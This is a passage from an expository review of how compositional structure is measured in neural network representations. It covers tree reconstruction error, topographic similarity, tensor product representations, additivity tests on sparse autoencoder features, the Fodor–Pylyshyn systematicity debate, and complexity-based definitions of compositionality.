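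The study tested for right angles by comparing the directions in which vectors change for different attributes. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0. The average absolute cosine was 0.09 to 0.12 for trained networks and 0.32 for the random one. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because even random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these networks, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

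Uselis and colleagues also compared the fit with generalization by training linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and testing them on others. In all three datasets, classifiers tended to be more accurate for networks with a higher *R*². The pattern held for other training fractions, though it flattened when nearly all the networks did well. It also appeared when the classifiers were built from text descriptions such as "A picture of a large object" instead of trained.

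This doesn't show that additive structure causes generalization, since better networks may have more of both. The two scores are also not fully independent, because the same classifiers determine both the accuracy and which directions count towards *R*². Poor classifiers could therefore lower both scores.

### When the choices decide the verdict

The researcher has to choose the attributes for the additive model. Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, chose very different parts, the images produced by a wavelet transform. The transform splits an image into a blurred version and three images that contain the horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. Adding these four images restores the original exactly. A second level splits the blurred version again, which gives seven parts.

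Unlike "blue", each of these parts is an image that the network can process by itself. Purushottamdas and colleagues ran the parts through a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network. They combined the resulting vectors and passed the result to the network's own classifier. The table shows how often the classifier named the right object for one of the networks.

| | Original image | Plain sum of the parts | Weighted sum of the parts |
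|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts | 79.2% | 13% | 77.5% |
| Seven parts | 83% | 0.5% | 51% |

The same network looks almost perfectly compositional with four parts and learned weights, but not with seven parts or with a plain sum. How compositional it looks therefore depends on the choice of parts and composition function.

Composition may contribute little even to the best result. The learned weights were 2.02 for the blurred image and −0.18, 0.43 and 0.18 for the three detail images. A slightly blurred photograph is usually still recognizable, so the blurred image's vector might do nearly as well by itself. The study does not report this necessary baseline. A second level of splitting makes the blurred part much blurrier, which could explain the drop to 51%.

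The test is also more lenient than tree reconstruction error, because many different vectors lead the classifier to the same answer. Purushottamdas and colleagues chose the weights to reproduce the classifier's output because they consider distances between such large vectors unreliable. When they required the weights to be positive and add up to 1, the blurred image's weight fell from 2.02 to 0.66, and accuracy barely changed.

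Even with fixed parts, the choice of distance measure can change which of two networks looks more compositional. *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* compared a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. With a linear function for combining an object's attributes, the autoencoder had lower tree reconstruction error under Euclidean distance (4.47 against 4.61) but higher error under L1 distance (21.5 against 19.5).

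The study's main finding was more robust. Both kinds of network had lower errors if they learned from images with captions instead of images alone, with every distance and composition function the study used. The size of this advantage depended on the composition function. For the adversarial network, captions lowered the Euclidean error by 2.56 with the linear function but only 0.62 with a three-layer neural network. The study didn't compare the errors with those for shuffled attributes, so some of the advantage could come from differences in the scale of the vectors.

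## Does a good fit show that the network uses the parts?

A good fit shows only that some combination of parts comes close to the vectors or messages the network produces. It does not show that someone could recover the parts from those vectors or messages. Nor does it show that the network's later computation depends on the parts, which is a stronger claim.

Messages can fit a compositional model without letting a receiver recover the attributes, and vice versa. The constant code fits a compositional model perfectly, but nobody can recover the colour from a message that is always "ac". In the parity code, the receiver can recover both colour and shape, although no additive model fits the messages.

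A network can also leave parts unused even when they can be recovered from its representation. Suppose a network represents each of our four objects with two numbers. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. With addition as the composition function, the tree reconstruction error is 0, and the topographic similarity is 1. A simple classifier can also read off the colour without error. But if the network's only task is to name the shape, its last layer can multiply the first number by zero, so changing that number doesn't affect the output.

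If we attached a different last layer that used both numbers, neither score would change. Tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity depend only on the inputs and their representations, not on what a receiver or a later layer does with them. They are therefore direct evidence only about whether a combination of parts approximates the representations.

Researchers often test whether the parts are recoverable by probing, which means training a classifier to predict a property such as colour from a network's vectors. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, point out that a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the parts, since networks sometimes fail at a task even though their vectors contain the necessary information. To test use, researchers have to change the representation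 and observe the output, as Chaabouni and colleagues did when they shuffled the symbols in one position of the messages.

### Binding words to roles

Several experiments of this kind rely on tensor product representations, which Smolensky introduced in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). These representations encode order, which plain addition ignores. For example, if the vector for "house" is (1, 2) and the vector for "boat" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in either order, so addition gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same representation.

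A tensor product representation also has a vector for each role that a word can play. Let the role of first word be (1, 1) and the role of second word be (1, −1). To bind a word (the filler) to its role, we multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. This gives a grid with two rows for each word, and the sum of these grids represents the whole.

| | First word, bound | Second word, bound | Sum |
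|---|---|---|---|
| houseboat, row 1 | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |
| houseboat, row 2 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| boathouse, row 1 | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4, 2 |
| boathouse, row 2 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | 3, −1 |

The two sums now differ, and we can recover the words from them. To get the first word of "houseboat", we multiply each row of the sum by the role vector (1, 1) entry by entry, add the two products and divide by 2. The rows give (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "house". Doing the same with (1, −1) gives (3, 1), the vector for "boat".

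This simple recipe works because the two role vectors are perpendicular. Recovery is still possible with other role vectors as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. If all roles have the same vector, the method is no better than addition. If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each word gets its own column, which amounts to concatenation.

Fitting such a model is a form of tree reconstruction error. The derivation lists every word with its role, and the composition function adds the bound pairs. The researcher still has to choose the roles.

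### Replacing the encoder

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder, on sequences of up to six digits. The encoder turned the digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and the decoder had to produce the output from that vector alone. In the simplest task, the output was the same sequence, and standard networks got 99.9% of sequences right.

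McCoy and colleagues then fitted a tensor product decomposition network to the encoder's vectors. The network learns a vector for each digit and each role, binds each digit's vector to its role's vector, adds up the results, and uses a matrix to map the sum to 60 numbers. Training minimizes the squared distance between this output and the encoder's vector.

Next, they replaced the encoder with the fitted model, without training the decoder further. Substitution accuracy is the share of sequences that the decoder still got right. Unlike cosine similarity, it can't be high just because the vectors share a large mean, since the decoder needs the differences between vectors to tell sequences apart.

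The researchers compared six kinds of roles for a digit: its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its pair of neighbouring digits, its position in a tree, and a "bag of words" role that was the same for all digits. The table shows the average substitution accuracy over five training runs for four tasks. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

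| Task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The roles suit the tasks. For example, when the network has to sort the digits, their original order doesn't matter, and a model that ignores order works almost as well as the others. The encoder read the digits in order in all four tasks, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether the vectors preserve order.

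Using both positions gives the best result in every row, partly because it is the most flexible of the position schemes. Sequences of up to six digits have 21 combinations of left and right position, but only six positions counted from either side. Flexibility can't explain everything, though, because ten digits give over 100 possible pairs of neighbours, and roles based on those pairs mostly did badly. Overfitting is also unlikely, since the model has about 24,000 parameters and the 40,000 training vectors contain 2.4 million numbers.

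The fit shows less about reuse than the model's name suggests. McCoy and colleagues gave each digit and each role a vector of 20 numbers. With ten digits and six roles, that is enough for the final matrix to map each digit-role pair to any vector. So the model could represent a 5 in first position and a 5 in third position in unrelated ways. Its only constraint is that it must add up the contributions of the positions.

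An appendix reports a stricter test on a network trained to reverse sequences. When the model represented each digit with only three numbers, it had to describe the digits in much the same way at every position, and its substitution accuracy was still 0.82. This result is better evidence than the nearly perfect scores in the table that the network reuses a digit's representation.

The structure of the encoder's vectors also depends heavily on the decoder's architecture, a dependence that no measure of the vectors alone would reveal. In the copying task, networks with a tree-shaped encoder and decoder had a substitution accuracy of 0.96 with tree roles and below 0.1 with every other kind. When only the decoder was tree-shaped, tree roles still reached 0.88. When only the encoder was tree-shaped, roles based on both positions did best, with 0.87.

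When both networks were bidirectional, no kind of role scored above 0.18. Those networks copied only 83% of sequences correctly, so they may not have learned any robust way to represent order. They may also have used roles that nobody tried, or something other than a tensor product representation.

### Sentences as bags of words

The results were much weaker for four networks that turn English sentences into vectors. McCoy and colleagues used each network's own word vectors and fitted only the roles and linear transformations. They then tested the approximations on existing language tasks. The table gives the accuracy on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier was trained on the original vectors.

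| Network | Original vectors | Bag of words | Best roles with order or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| SPINN | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Skip-thought | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Structured roles clearly help for SPINN, which processes sentences as trees, and help a little for InferSent. For Skip-thought, every approximation performs close to chance. On the other three tasks, a bag of words does about as well as any other approximation.

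The networks do represent some order. McCoy and colleagues also tested analogies such as "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know". This analogy should hold if each word's role is its position counted from the left, because "now" is the third word in both sentences, but not if positions are counted from the right. For all four networks, analogies that depend on a word's position from both ends held better than those that require only a bag of words.

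McCoy and colleagues suggest that the vectors are a bag of words with some incomplete information about structure. They call this a lack of robust compositional structure, but a bag of words is a sum of parts, so tree reconstruction error with addition would count it as evidence of compositionality. A network could therefore get a low error while largely ignoring sentence structure. The training task is one likely cause of the vectors' incomplete structure, since other researchers had reached high accuracy on the same kind of inference task with a model that ignores word order.

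### Editing one word at a time

Soulos and colleagues trained a network to assign roles to words, so they didn't have to guess the roles. They used it to study a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump opposite left", which means turning left twice and then jumping. The recurrent network got 98.5% of test commands right. Substitution accuracy was 94.8% with the learned roles, compared with at most 44% with hand-made ones.

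Learned roles are open to the same objection as an unrestricted composition function. If a word's role can depend on the whole command, a model with enough roles can store every command separately. But when Soulos and colleagues limited each word to a single role instead of a mixture and refitted the model, accuracy was still 92.4%. The role learner used only 16 of its 50 available roles. Soulos and colleagues also wrote 47 rules by hand that predict the roles of all words in 98.7% of commands, whereas a lookup table could need up to 151,688 entries, one for each word in each command.

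They then tested whether individual words have the right effect. From the encoder's vector for "jump opposite left", they subtracted the bound vector for "opposite" and added the one for "around". If the decoder uses these parts, its output should change from turning left twice and then jumping once to turning left and then jumping, repeated four times. In a longer example, they made five such edits in a row, changing both actions, a direction, a number of repetitions and a manner of turning, and the output was correct after each one. Across many commands, the output matched the predicted change with high accuracy, even after long series of edits.

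To see what these edits add to substitution accuracy, let *E*(*S*) be the encoder's vector for a command *S* and *T*(*S*) the model's approximation. If an edit turns *S* into *S*′, the edited vector is

*E*(*S*) − *T*(*S*) + *T*(*S*′)

Substitution accuracy shows how well the decoder handles *T*(*S*′) alone. The edited vector also contains *E*(*S*) − *T*(*S*), which is everything about the old command that the model failed to capture. If that remainder contained a second copy of "opposite" and the decoder relied on it, the edit would fail. The edits therefore test whether the decoder uses the parts in the model rather than a duplicate in the remainder.

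However, an edit sometimes has to change more than one word. In "walk after jump opposite left twice", the rules give "jump" role 17 and "opposite" role 10. Replacing "twice" with "thrice" swaps those two roles, so Soulos and colleagues also have to update "jump" and "opposite". They did not replace "and" or "after", because those words affect too many other roles. The parts control the output, but they are less independent than the words of the command.

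Soulos and colleagues suggest that such a complicated scheme could explain why networks of this type fail on harder SCAN tests, where the new commands differ more from those in training. A network can use parts and still generalize badly if its way of assigning roles doesn't extend to new combinations.

For the sentence networks, learned roles had mixed effects compared with a bag of words. They lowered the squared error by 41% for the Stanford sentiment model but by only 7% for InferSent, and they raised it slightly for Skip-thought.

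### Do the effects of features add up?

Even if later computation uses every part, the parts' combined effect on behaviour need not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures whether it does in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these dictionary vectors features and often try to interpret them individually.

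For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one layer. They removed random subsets of them, left everything else in the vector unchanged, and let the model continue. They then measured a behaviour, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct form of a verb over the wrong one. Let *g*(*S*) be the result when the model keeps the features in the set *S*. The additive model is

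*g*(*S*) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, over all features *i* in *S*

Ma and colleagues fitted the additive model to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. Their additivity residual is the share of variance in behaviour that the model does not explain.

Suppose there are two features, and the behaviour changes only if both are present. The results for the four combinations are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best additive model misses each result by 1/4, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance is 3/16, so the residual is 1/3. If the behaviour changes only when exactly one feature is present, the results follow the pattern of the parity code and the residual is 1. The behaviour depends on both features in both cases, so a high residual doesn't mean that the features have no effect. A low residual doesn't mean that they matter much either, because the residual is relative to the variance, which may be tiny.

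A low residual could also have nothing to do with the features, because if the rest of the model were linear, the effects of any set of vectors would add up. Ma and colleagues therefore used a random rotation to mix the 16 feature vectors into 16 others with the same sum and span. They tested six behaviours in each of the three models. The table shows the median residuals for some of these 18 combinations.

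| Model and behaviour | Features | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-3 4B, factual recall | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Gemma-3 4B, identifying the indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The features had the lower median in all 18 combinations, which is good evidence that they divide up the vector better than a random split does. But an additive model also explained 82% to 98% of the variance for the rotated vectors, compared with 89% to 98% for the features. Most of the additivity therefore comes from the rest of the model, which responds almost linearly to these changes.

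Layer depth has a similar effect. In eight of nine comparisons, the residual was lower at a late layer than at an early one. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.27 to 0.06. Less computation remains after a late layer, and the residuals of the rotated vectors also fell in eight of nine comparisons.

Adding features was far less predictable than removing them. Ma and colleagues took 16 published feature directions for steering Llama-3.1 8B, added different combinations of them at 16 layers, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including an interaction for every pair of features reduced this to 39%. Knowing what each direction does alone is therefore often not enough to predict what a combination will do.

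The study also compared six autoencoders at a single layer of a smaller model. An autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy had almost no correlation with how often the additive model was wrong about the direction of a change in behaviour. The additivity residual had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with those mistakes. This is consistent with the idea that a good fit and predictable effects are different things, but the comparison favours the residual because both the residual and the mistakes come from the same additive model, and because the experiment doesn't change the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

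### Can a part that is merely recoverable cause anything?

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that thoughts have constituents and that mental processes are sensitive to them. They argued that neural networks could not explain systematicity without such constituents.

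In reply, van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) distinguished two ways a representation can have constituents. In concatenative compositionality, the whole physically contains its parts, as "P & Q" contains "P". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole.

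Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, which turns logical formulas into numbers. If the negation sign has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. We can recover the 3 and the 5 by factoring, but the numeral "1944" contains neither. Van Gelder counts tensor product representations as compositional in this functional sense.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, object that functional compositionality isn't enough. On their definition, one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. Our representation of "houseboat" consists of the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1. The network would contain no separate copy of the vector for "house", so that vector couldn't cause anything. We can calculate it, but the network's units respond only to the activity that occurs. Aydede,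 in *Language of Thought*, asks whether a language of thought requires its symbols to be explicitly present in this way.

Smolensky argues that constituents can explain what a network does even though the units cause its behaviour. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, he describes a research programme for computing symbolic functions without computing over symbols. A symbol is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit contributes to many symbols. Guarini (1996) defends this division into two levels. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still unconvinced and argued that a vector encoding a tree of constituents does not contain the tree. According to the blog post *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky said that the exchange ended with neither side persuaded.

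The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Suppose a unit adds the two numbers in the first row of our "houseboat" representation and halves the result. Its output is 1, the first number in the vector for "house". This output depends only on the first word, although no unit holds that word separately. If a cause is something we can change to alter the outcome, the edits by Soulos and colleagues are strong evidence that constituents of this kind are causes.

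Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the edits changed the activity of 100 units, and that "replacing 'opposite'" is just the researcher's description of this change. But some descriptions work better than others, which is a reason to prefer one way of dividing up a vector over another. The hand-made roles mostly failed for the SCAN network, and rotated vectors had less additive effects than features, though the difference was sometimes tiny.

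A good fit alone supports neither side, and most of the results on internal vectors in the previous section show only a good fit. The error can be 0 both for the message "ac", which contains its parts, and for the "houseboat" representation, which does not. McCoy and colleagues' results for digits support van Gelder, because the fitted model builds the whole from its parts and the decoder of a copying network recovers the parts from that whole. Van Gelder admitted that connectionists had hardly begun to build processes that are sensitive to structure. The digit and SCAN networks learned such processes through ordinary training, at least for small artificial tasks.

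Physical presence doesn't guarantee a causal role either. In a compositional code, every message contains a symbol for the colour, but a receiver could still look up each whole message in a table. The symbol would be a constituent of the message by Fodor and McLaughlin's criterion, but we would still need an experiment to find out whether the receiver uses it.

Fodor and McLaughlin have a better case when they demand an explanation of why a mind has to be systematic, not just a demonstration that a network can be. Hadley disputes their argument and doubts that any existing connectionist system would pass if it were correct. But the experiments show that systematic representations are not guaranteed, since the same architecture kept track of positions when it had to copy digits and discarded them when it had to sort. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025)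 notes that many recent benchmarks and architectures claim to address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. As the title indicates, systematic behaviour is distinct from systematic representations, so a high benchmark score doesn't show that a network has constituents, let alone that it had to develop them.

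## Can compositionality be measured without fixing the parts in advance?

Both measures depend on how the researcher divides the inputs into parts, and a different division can reverse the result. When we describe our four objects by colour and shape, the parity code has a topographic similarity of −0.5 and a tree reconstruction error of 1.0. We could instead describe them by parity and shape, with the blue circle and the red square as even and the other two objects as odd.

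| Object | New description | Message in the parity code |
|---|---|---|
| blue circle | ⟨even, circle⟩ | ac |
| blue square | ⟨odd, square⟩ | bd |
| red circle | ⟨odd, circle⟩ | bc |
| red square | ⟨even, square⟩ | ad |

Now "a" means even and "b" means odd, so the topographic similarity is 1 and the tree reconstruction error is 0. The compositional code, which had perfect scores when the inputs were described by colour and shape, now has a topographic similarity of −0.5 and a tree reconstruction error of 1.0. Each score therefore depends on both the code and the researcher's analysis of its inputs.

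A third description uses parity and colour. Each of the 24 codes that use these four messages has perfect scores under exactly one of the three descriptions, so a researcher who tries all three and reports the best score will find every code perfectly compositional. The same problem occurs in larger worlds. Suppose a holistic code gives each of 625 objects its own random pair of letters. If the researcher describes each object by two invented attributes, the first and second letters of its message, this code also has perfect scores. A free choice of parts makes the measures as uninformative as a free choice of composition function.

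We can define parity in terms of colour and shape, but we can equally define colour in terms of parity and shape, since a blue object is either an even circle or an odd square. The definitions therefore don't make colour a more genuine attribute than parity. A reason to prefer colour has to come from outside the code. For example, if the receiver has to name the colour, a separate symbol for it makes the task easier.

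Trained agents also use properties that the experimenter didn't list. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, the images show two shapes and their relative position. The algorithm groups messages by a property of the image and looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. In one set of runs, it found a message for images whose two shapes were filled but different. The message didn't reveal which shape was the square and which was the circle, and no symbol indicated their relative position. The topographic similarity, computed from the two shapes and their position, was only about 0.13. Using "filled" as a part would describe this code better, but the algorithm could find it only because the researchers had added it to the list of properties.

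### Searching for the parts

The researcher could search for the derivations instead of supplying them. Andreas notes that this means solving a grammar induction problem (working out a grammar from unanalysed examples) while also fitting the primitive vectors. The search also needs a penalty for complex solutions. Without one, it can treat every object as a primitive with its own vector, which brings the error to 0 for any system.

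The fused topographic similarity in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* involves a small search of this kind, because it takes the best score over all pairs of attributes. The more analyses a researcher tries, the higher the best score gets by chance alone.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose a general penalty, the length of a complete description of the data. They build on Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A text that repeats "ab" 500 times has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a text of 1,000 random letters has high complexity because the program has to contain the letters themselves. The conditional complexity K(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it receives *y* as input. The choice of programming language changes these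 values by at most a constant that doesn't depend on *x*.

Let *Z* be the list of vectors that a network produces for a set of inputs. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for *Z* first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for every vector and then converts the sentences into vectors. The length of this program has four terms:

K(*Z*) = K(*p*) + K(*W*|*p*) + K(*f*) + K(*Z*|*W*, *f*)

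- K(*p*) is the cost of the language, a probability distribution over sentences.
- K(*W*|*p*) is the cost of the sentences *W*. A sentence with probability *p*(*w*) takes −log₂ *p*(*w*) bits, so common sentences are cheap.
- K(*f*) is the cost of the rule *f* that converts sentences into vectors.
- K(*Z*|*W*, *f*) is the cost of correcting the rule's errors.

The language, sentences and rule are the ones that minimize the total, so the researcher doesn't choose the parts. The third term penalizes complicated composition functions, which Andreas has to exclude by hand. The last term resembles tree reconstruction error.

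The compositionality of *Z* is the ratio of the whole description to the part that remains when the sentences are known:

C(*Z*) = K(*Z*) / K(*Z*|*W*), where K(*Z*|*W*) = K(*f*) + K(*Z*|*W*, *f*)

The ratio is high if the vectors contain a lot of information and a short rule can produce them from sentences. It is close to 1 if the rule and the corrections make up nearly the whole description.

### Lookup tables and constant codes

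To illustrate the ratio, suppose a network produces 10,000 vectors for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes, and writing out one vector takes 1,000 bits. Each sentence has a word for the colour and a word for the shape, which takes 9.3 bits. We ignore the bits needed to describe the language and assume that the rule makes no errors.

| Representation | Bits for sentences | Bits for the rule | C(*Z*) |
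|---|---|---|---|
| Colour gives one half of the vector, shape the other | 92,900 | 25,000 | 4.7 |
| Unrelated vector for every combination | 92,900 | 625,000 | 1.1 |
| Same vector for every object | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the rule has to store 50 half-vectors, and in the second it is a lookup table with 625 entries. The difference grows quickly with sentence length, because a table for all sentences of *M* words from a vocabulary of *V* has *V*ᴹ entries, while a rule that handles each word separately needs a number of entries proportional to *V*. The constant representation has the lowest possible score, although its tree reconstruction error is 0, the best possible value.

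The ratio also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 vectors, the first two scores rise to 38 and 2.5, although the representations follow the same rules. Noise causes a worse problem, because the total number of bits needed for corrections grows with the number of vectors, while the number needed to describe the rule stays fixed. If each vector needs 10 bits of correction, the first two scores are 1.74 and 1.13 for 10,000 vectors, but 1.93 and 1.92 for ten million. With enough noisy data, the definition barely distinguishes a compositional rule from a lookup table.

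Leaving out the derivations also has a drawback. C(*Z*) is computed without the inputs, so it can't show whether the parts of a message correspond to parts of the object. All 24 codes in our small world use the same four messages, so they have the same score. In the larger world, a compositional code and a random reshuffling of its 625 messages would also score the same.

Elmoznino and colleagues have a second definition for cases where the sentences are given:

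Cᴸ(*Z*) = K(*Z*) / K(*Z*|*W*ᴸ)

In a signalling game, *W*ᴸ contains the messages and *Z* contains the objects. The definition then measures how much the messages shorten a description of the objects, so it concerns the receiver's problem more than the sender's. A constant code scores 1 because its messages don't shorten the description.

### Tests with known rules

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested C(*Z*) on vectors they generated with programs of the assumed form, which let them calculate every term. In the simplest programs, each word had a random vector, and a sentence's representation was its word vectors placed end to end. They compared C(*Z*) with topographic similarity, using the true sentences.

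| Change | C(*Z*) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences, same total vector length | rises | falls |
| Larger vocabulary | rises sharply, then falls | falls |
| Longer vectors, same sentences | falls | rises |
| Vectors for groups of words instead of single words | falls | falls |

They argue that topographic similarity contradicts intuition in the first three rows. A one-word sentence has no parts to combine, so longer sentences should count as more compositional. A vocabulary of one word can't express anything, but with a very large vocabulary, expressiveness comes more from the words than from combining them. Longer vectors make each word more complex without adding new combinations.

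Topographic similarity probably behaves this way because of the length of each word's vector. If the total length is fixed, longer sentences leave fewer numbers for each word. Distances between short random vectors vary widely, but a sentence distance that only counts differing words doesn't reflect this variation. Long random vectors are all about equally far apart, so the two sets of distances match more closely. The paper also reports the highest topographic similarity for a vocabulary of one word, where the correlation should be undefined because all sentences are identical. Its appendix gives two words as the smallest vocabulary tested.

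It is debatable whether these intuitions are about compositionality. All the representations except those in the last row follow the same rule, and the classical definition doesn't distinguish between them. C(*Z*) measures how much a representation expresses by combining parts. This is reasonable to measure, but a low value doesn't mean the rule is irregular.

A second set of programs used grammars, with a separate matrix for each grammatical rule. C(*Z*) fell as the number of rules increased. Topographic similarity followed this trend only loosely and varied much more than C(*Z*) did between grammars generated with the same settings.

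### Real languages and the choice of estimator

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues estimated K(*Z*|*W*ᴸ) with prequential coding. The researcher trains a network on some of the messages and their objects to predict the object from the message. The network then predicts the next objects, and the researcher records −log₂ of the probability it gave each one. The researcher adds these objects to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the process until the data run out. The estimate is the sum of the recorded values, so it is lower for a code that the network learns quickly.

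They applied this to a game with 64 objects, each with two attributes that take eight values. Listing the objects takes 6 bits each, or 384 bits in total. A lookup table from messages to objects is about the same size, so its ratio is about 1. A perfectly compositional code would need only two tables of eight 3-bit entries, or 48 bits, so the ideal ratio would be about 8.

Codes from ordinary training scored 1, which Elmoznino and colleagues interpret as an entirely arbitrary mapping. Codes from iterated learning, in which each generation of agents learns from the previous one, scored higher. Topographic similarity was also higher for the codes from iterated learning, but its values can't be interpreted as directly.

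However, a score near 1 can mean either that a code has no rule or that the network used for the estimate failed to learn it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that prequential coding presupposes a learning algorithm, including the network's architecture, the optimizer and the initial weights. Kharitonov and Baroni's sum-and-difference code has a short rule, so its true conditional complexity is low. But a prequential estimate with one of their recurrent networks would be high, because those networks learned the code slowly and generalized badly.

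In theory, too, a code can be simple without being compositional. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares all one-to-one codes for a given set of objects and shows that compositional codes have much lower upper bounds on their complexity than typical codes. With 25 colours, 25 shapes and 625 messages, listing an arbitrary assignment takes about 4,900 bits. A code with one position per attribute takes about 170 bits, to specify the order of the attributes and the symbol for each value. Elberg and colleagues make a similar comparison for random messages. Compositional codes are therefore simple, but so is the sum-and-difference code, which is not compositional.

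To compare human languages, Elmoznino and colleagues had a model translate 414,010 English image captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They used a vector from another model to represent each sentence's meaning. They assumed that K(*Z*) is the same for all five languages, so they could only compare relative scores. The scores were very similar, with Japanese slightly higher than the rest. Topographic similarity was near zero for most of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese.

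These results favour the new score over topographic similarity, which rates Japanese as less compositional than an unstructured language. They are weaker evidence that human languages are equally compositional, because the sentences came from machine translation, which may stay close to the English originals, and the vectors came from a single multilingual model.

Both experiments used Cᴸ, in which the researcher supplies the sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues only sketch a method for C(*Z*), the version that finds its own parts. A network would convert each vector into a sequence of symbols and back, learning to keep the sequences predictable and the errors small. They expect the result to depend on the architecture, training settings and amount of data, and acknowledge that simpler methods with a fixed linear rule might be more stable.

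### New structure when parts come together

A second definition from October 2026 drops the sentences altogether. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, start from descriptions with two components, a model that captures the regularities in an object and a remainder that lists everything else. For any string *x*, let *m*ₓ be the model in the shortest such description, or the simplest one if there is a tie. If *x* consists of two parts *a* and *b*, the new compositional structure is

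C(*a*, *b* → *x*) = K(*m*ₓ | *m*ₐ, *m*_b)

This is the amount of information needed to describe the model of the whole when the models of both parts are known. The main example is computer code, where the model is a library of reusable functions. Suppose two fragments each contain the same block of code once. Turning the block into a function doesn't shorten either fragment, but it does shorten the combined program, so the combined program's library contains something new. If both fragments already use the same library, or if they have nothing in common, combining them adds no new structure.

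We can apply this to a list of messages for objects with many colours and shapes. In a compositional code, the messages for blue objects contain an arbitrary symbol for each shape. The messages for red objects contain the same symbols, so a table of shape symbols becomes worthwhile when we join the two lists. Adding the messages for green objects reveals no new structure, because the table already lists their shape symbols. In a holistic code, we find no structure at any of these steps.

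But this result depends on how we divide the list. If we split the 625 messages into two random halves, each half already reveals the symbols for all colours and shapes, so joining them adds no new structure. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore define a profile, which records the new structure at every join in a chosen tree. They leave open which tree is right, but conjecture that it is the one whose joins add the most structure in total. The researcher no longer has to assign meanings to the parts but still has to choose them.

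The experiments generate new objects instead of scoring existing codes. In one, an evolutionary algorithm searched for strings of 128 symbols with a high score at every level of a fixed tree. The models were grammars, whose rules stand for repeated sequences and can contain other rules. In a comparison run, the algorithm maximized the total complexity of the grammar instead. Across ten repetitions, strings with a high compositional score had fewer and shorter but more deeply nested rules. A similar experiment with images produced repeated shapes and unified colour schemes, while the comparison run mostly produced unrelated bands of colour.

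So the score captures something other than the amount of structure. Its practical use for emergent codes is untested, and the exact quantity is again impossible to compute. The estimates depend on the methods used to fit and compare the models, and the experiments don't show how much the scores would change with other methods.

### Matching words to known concepts

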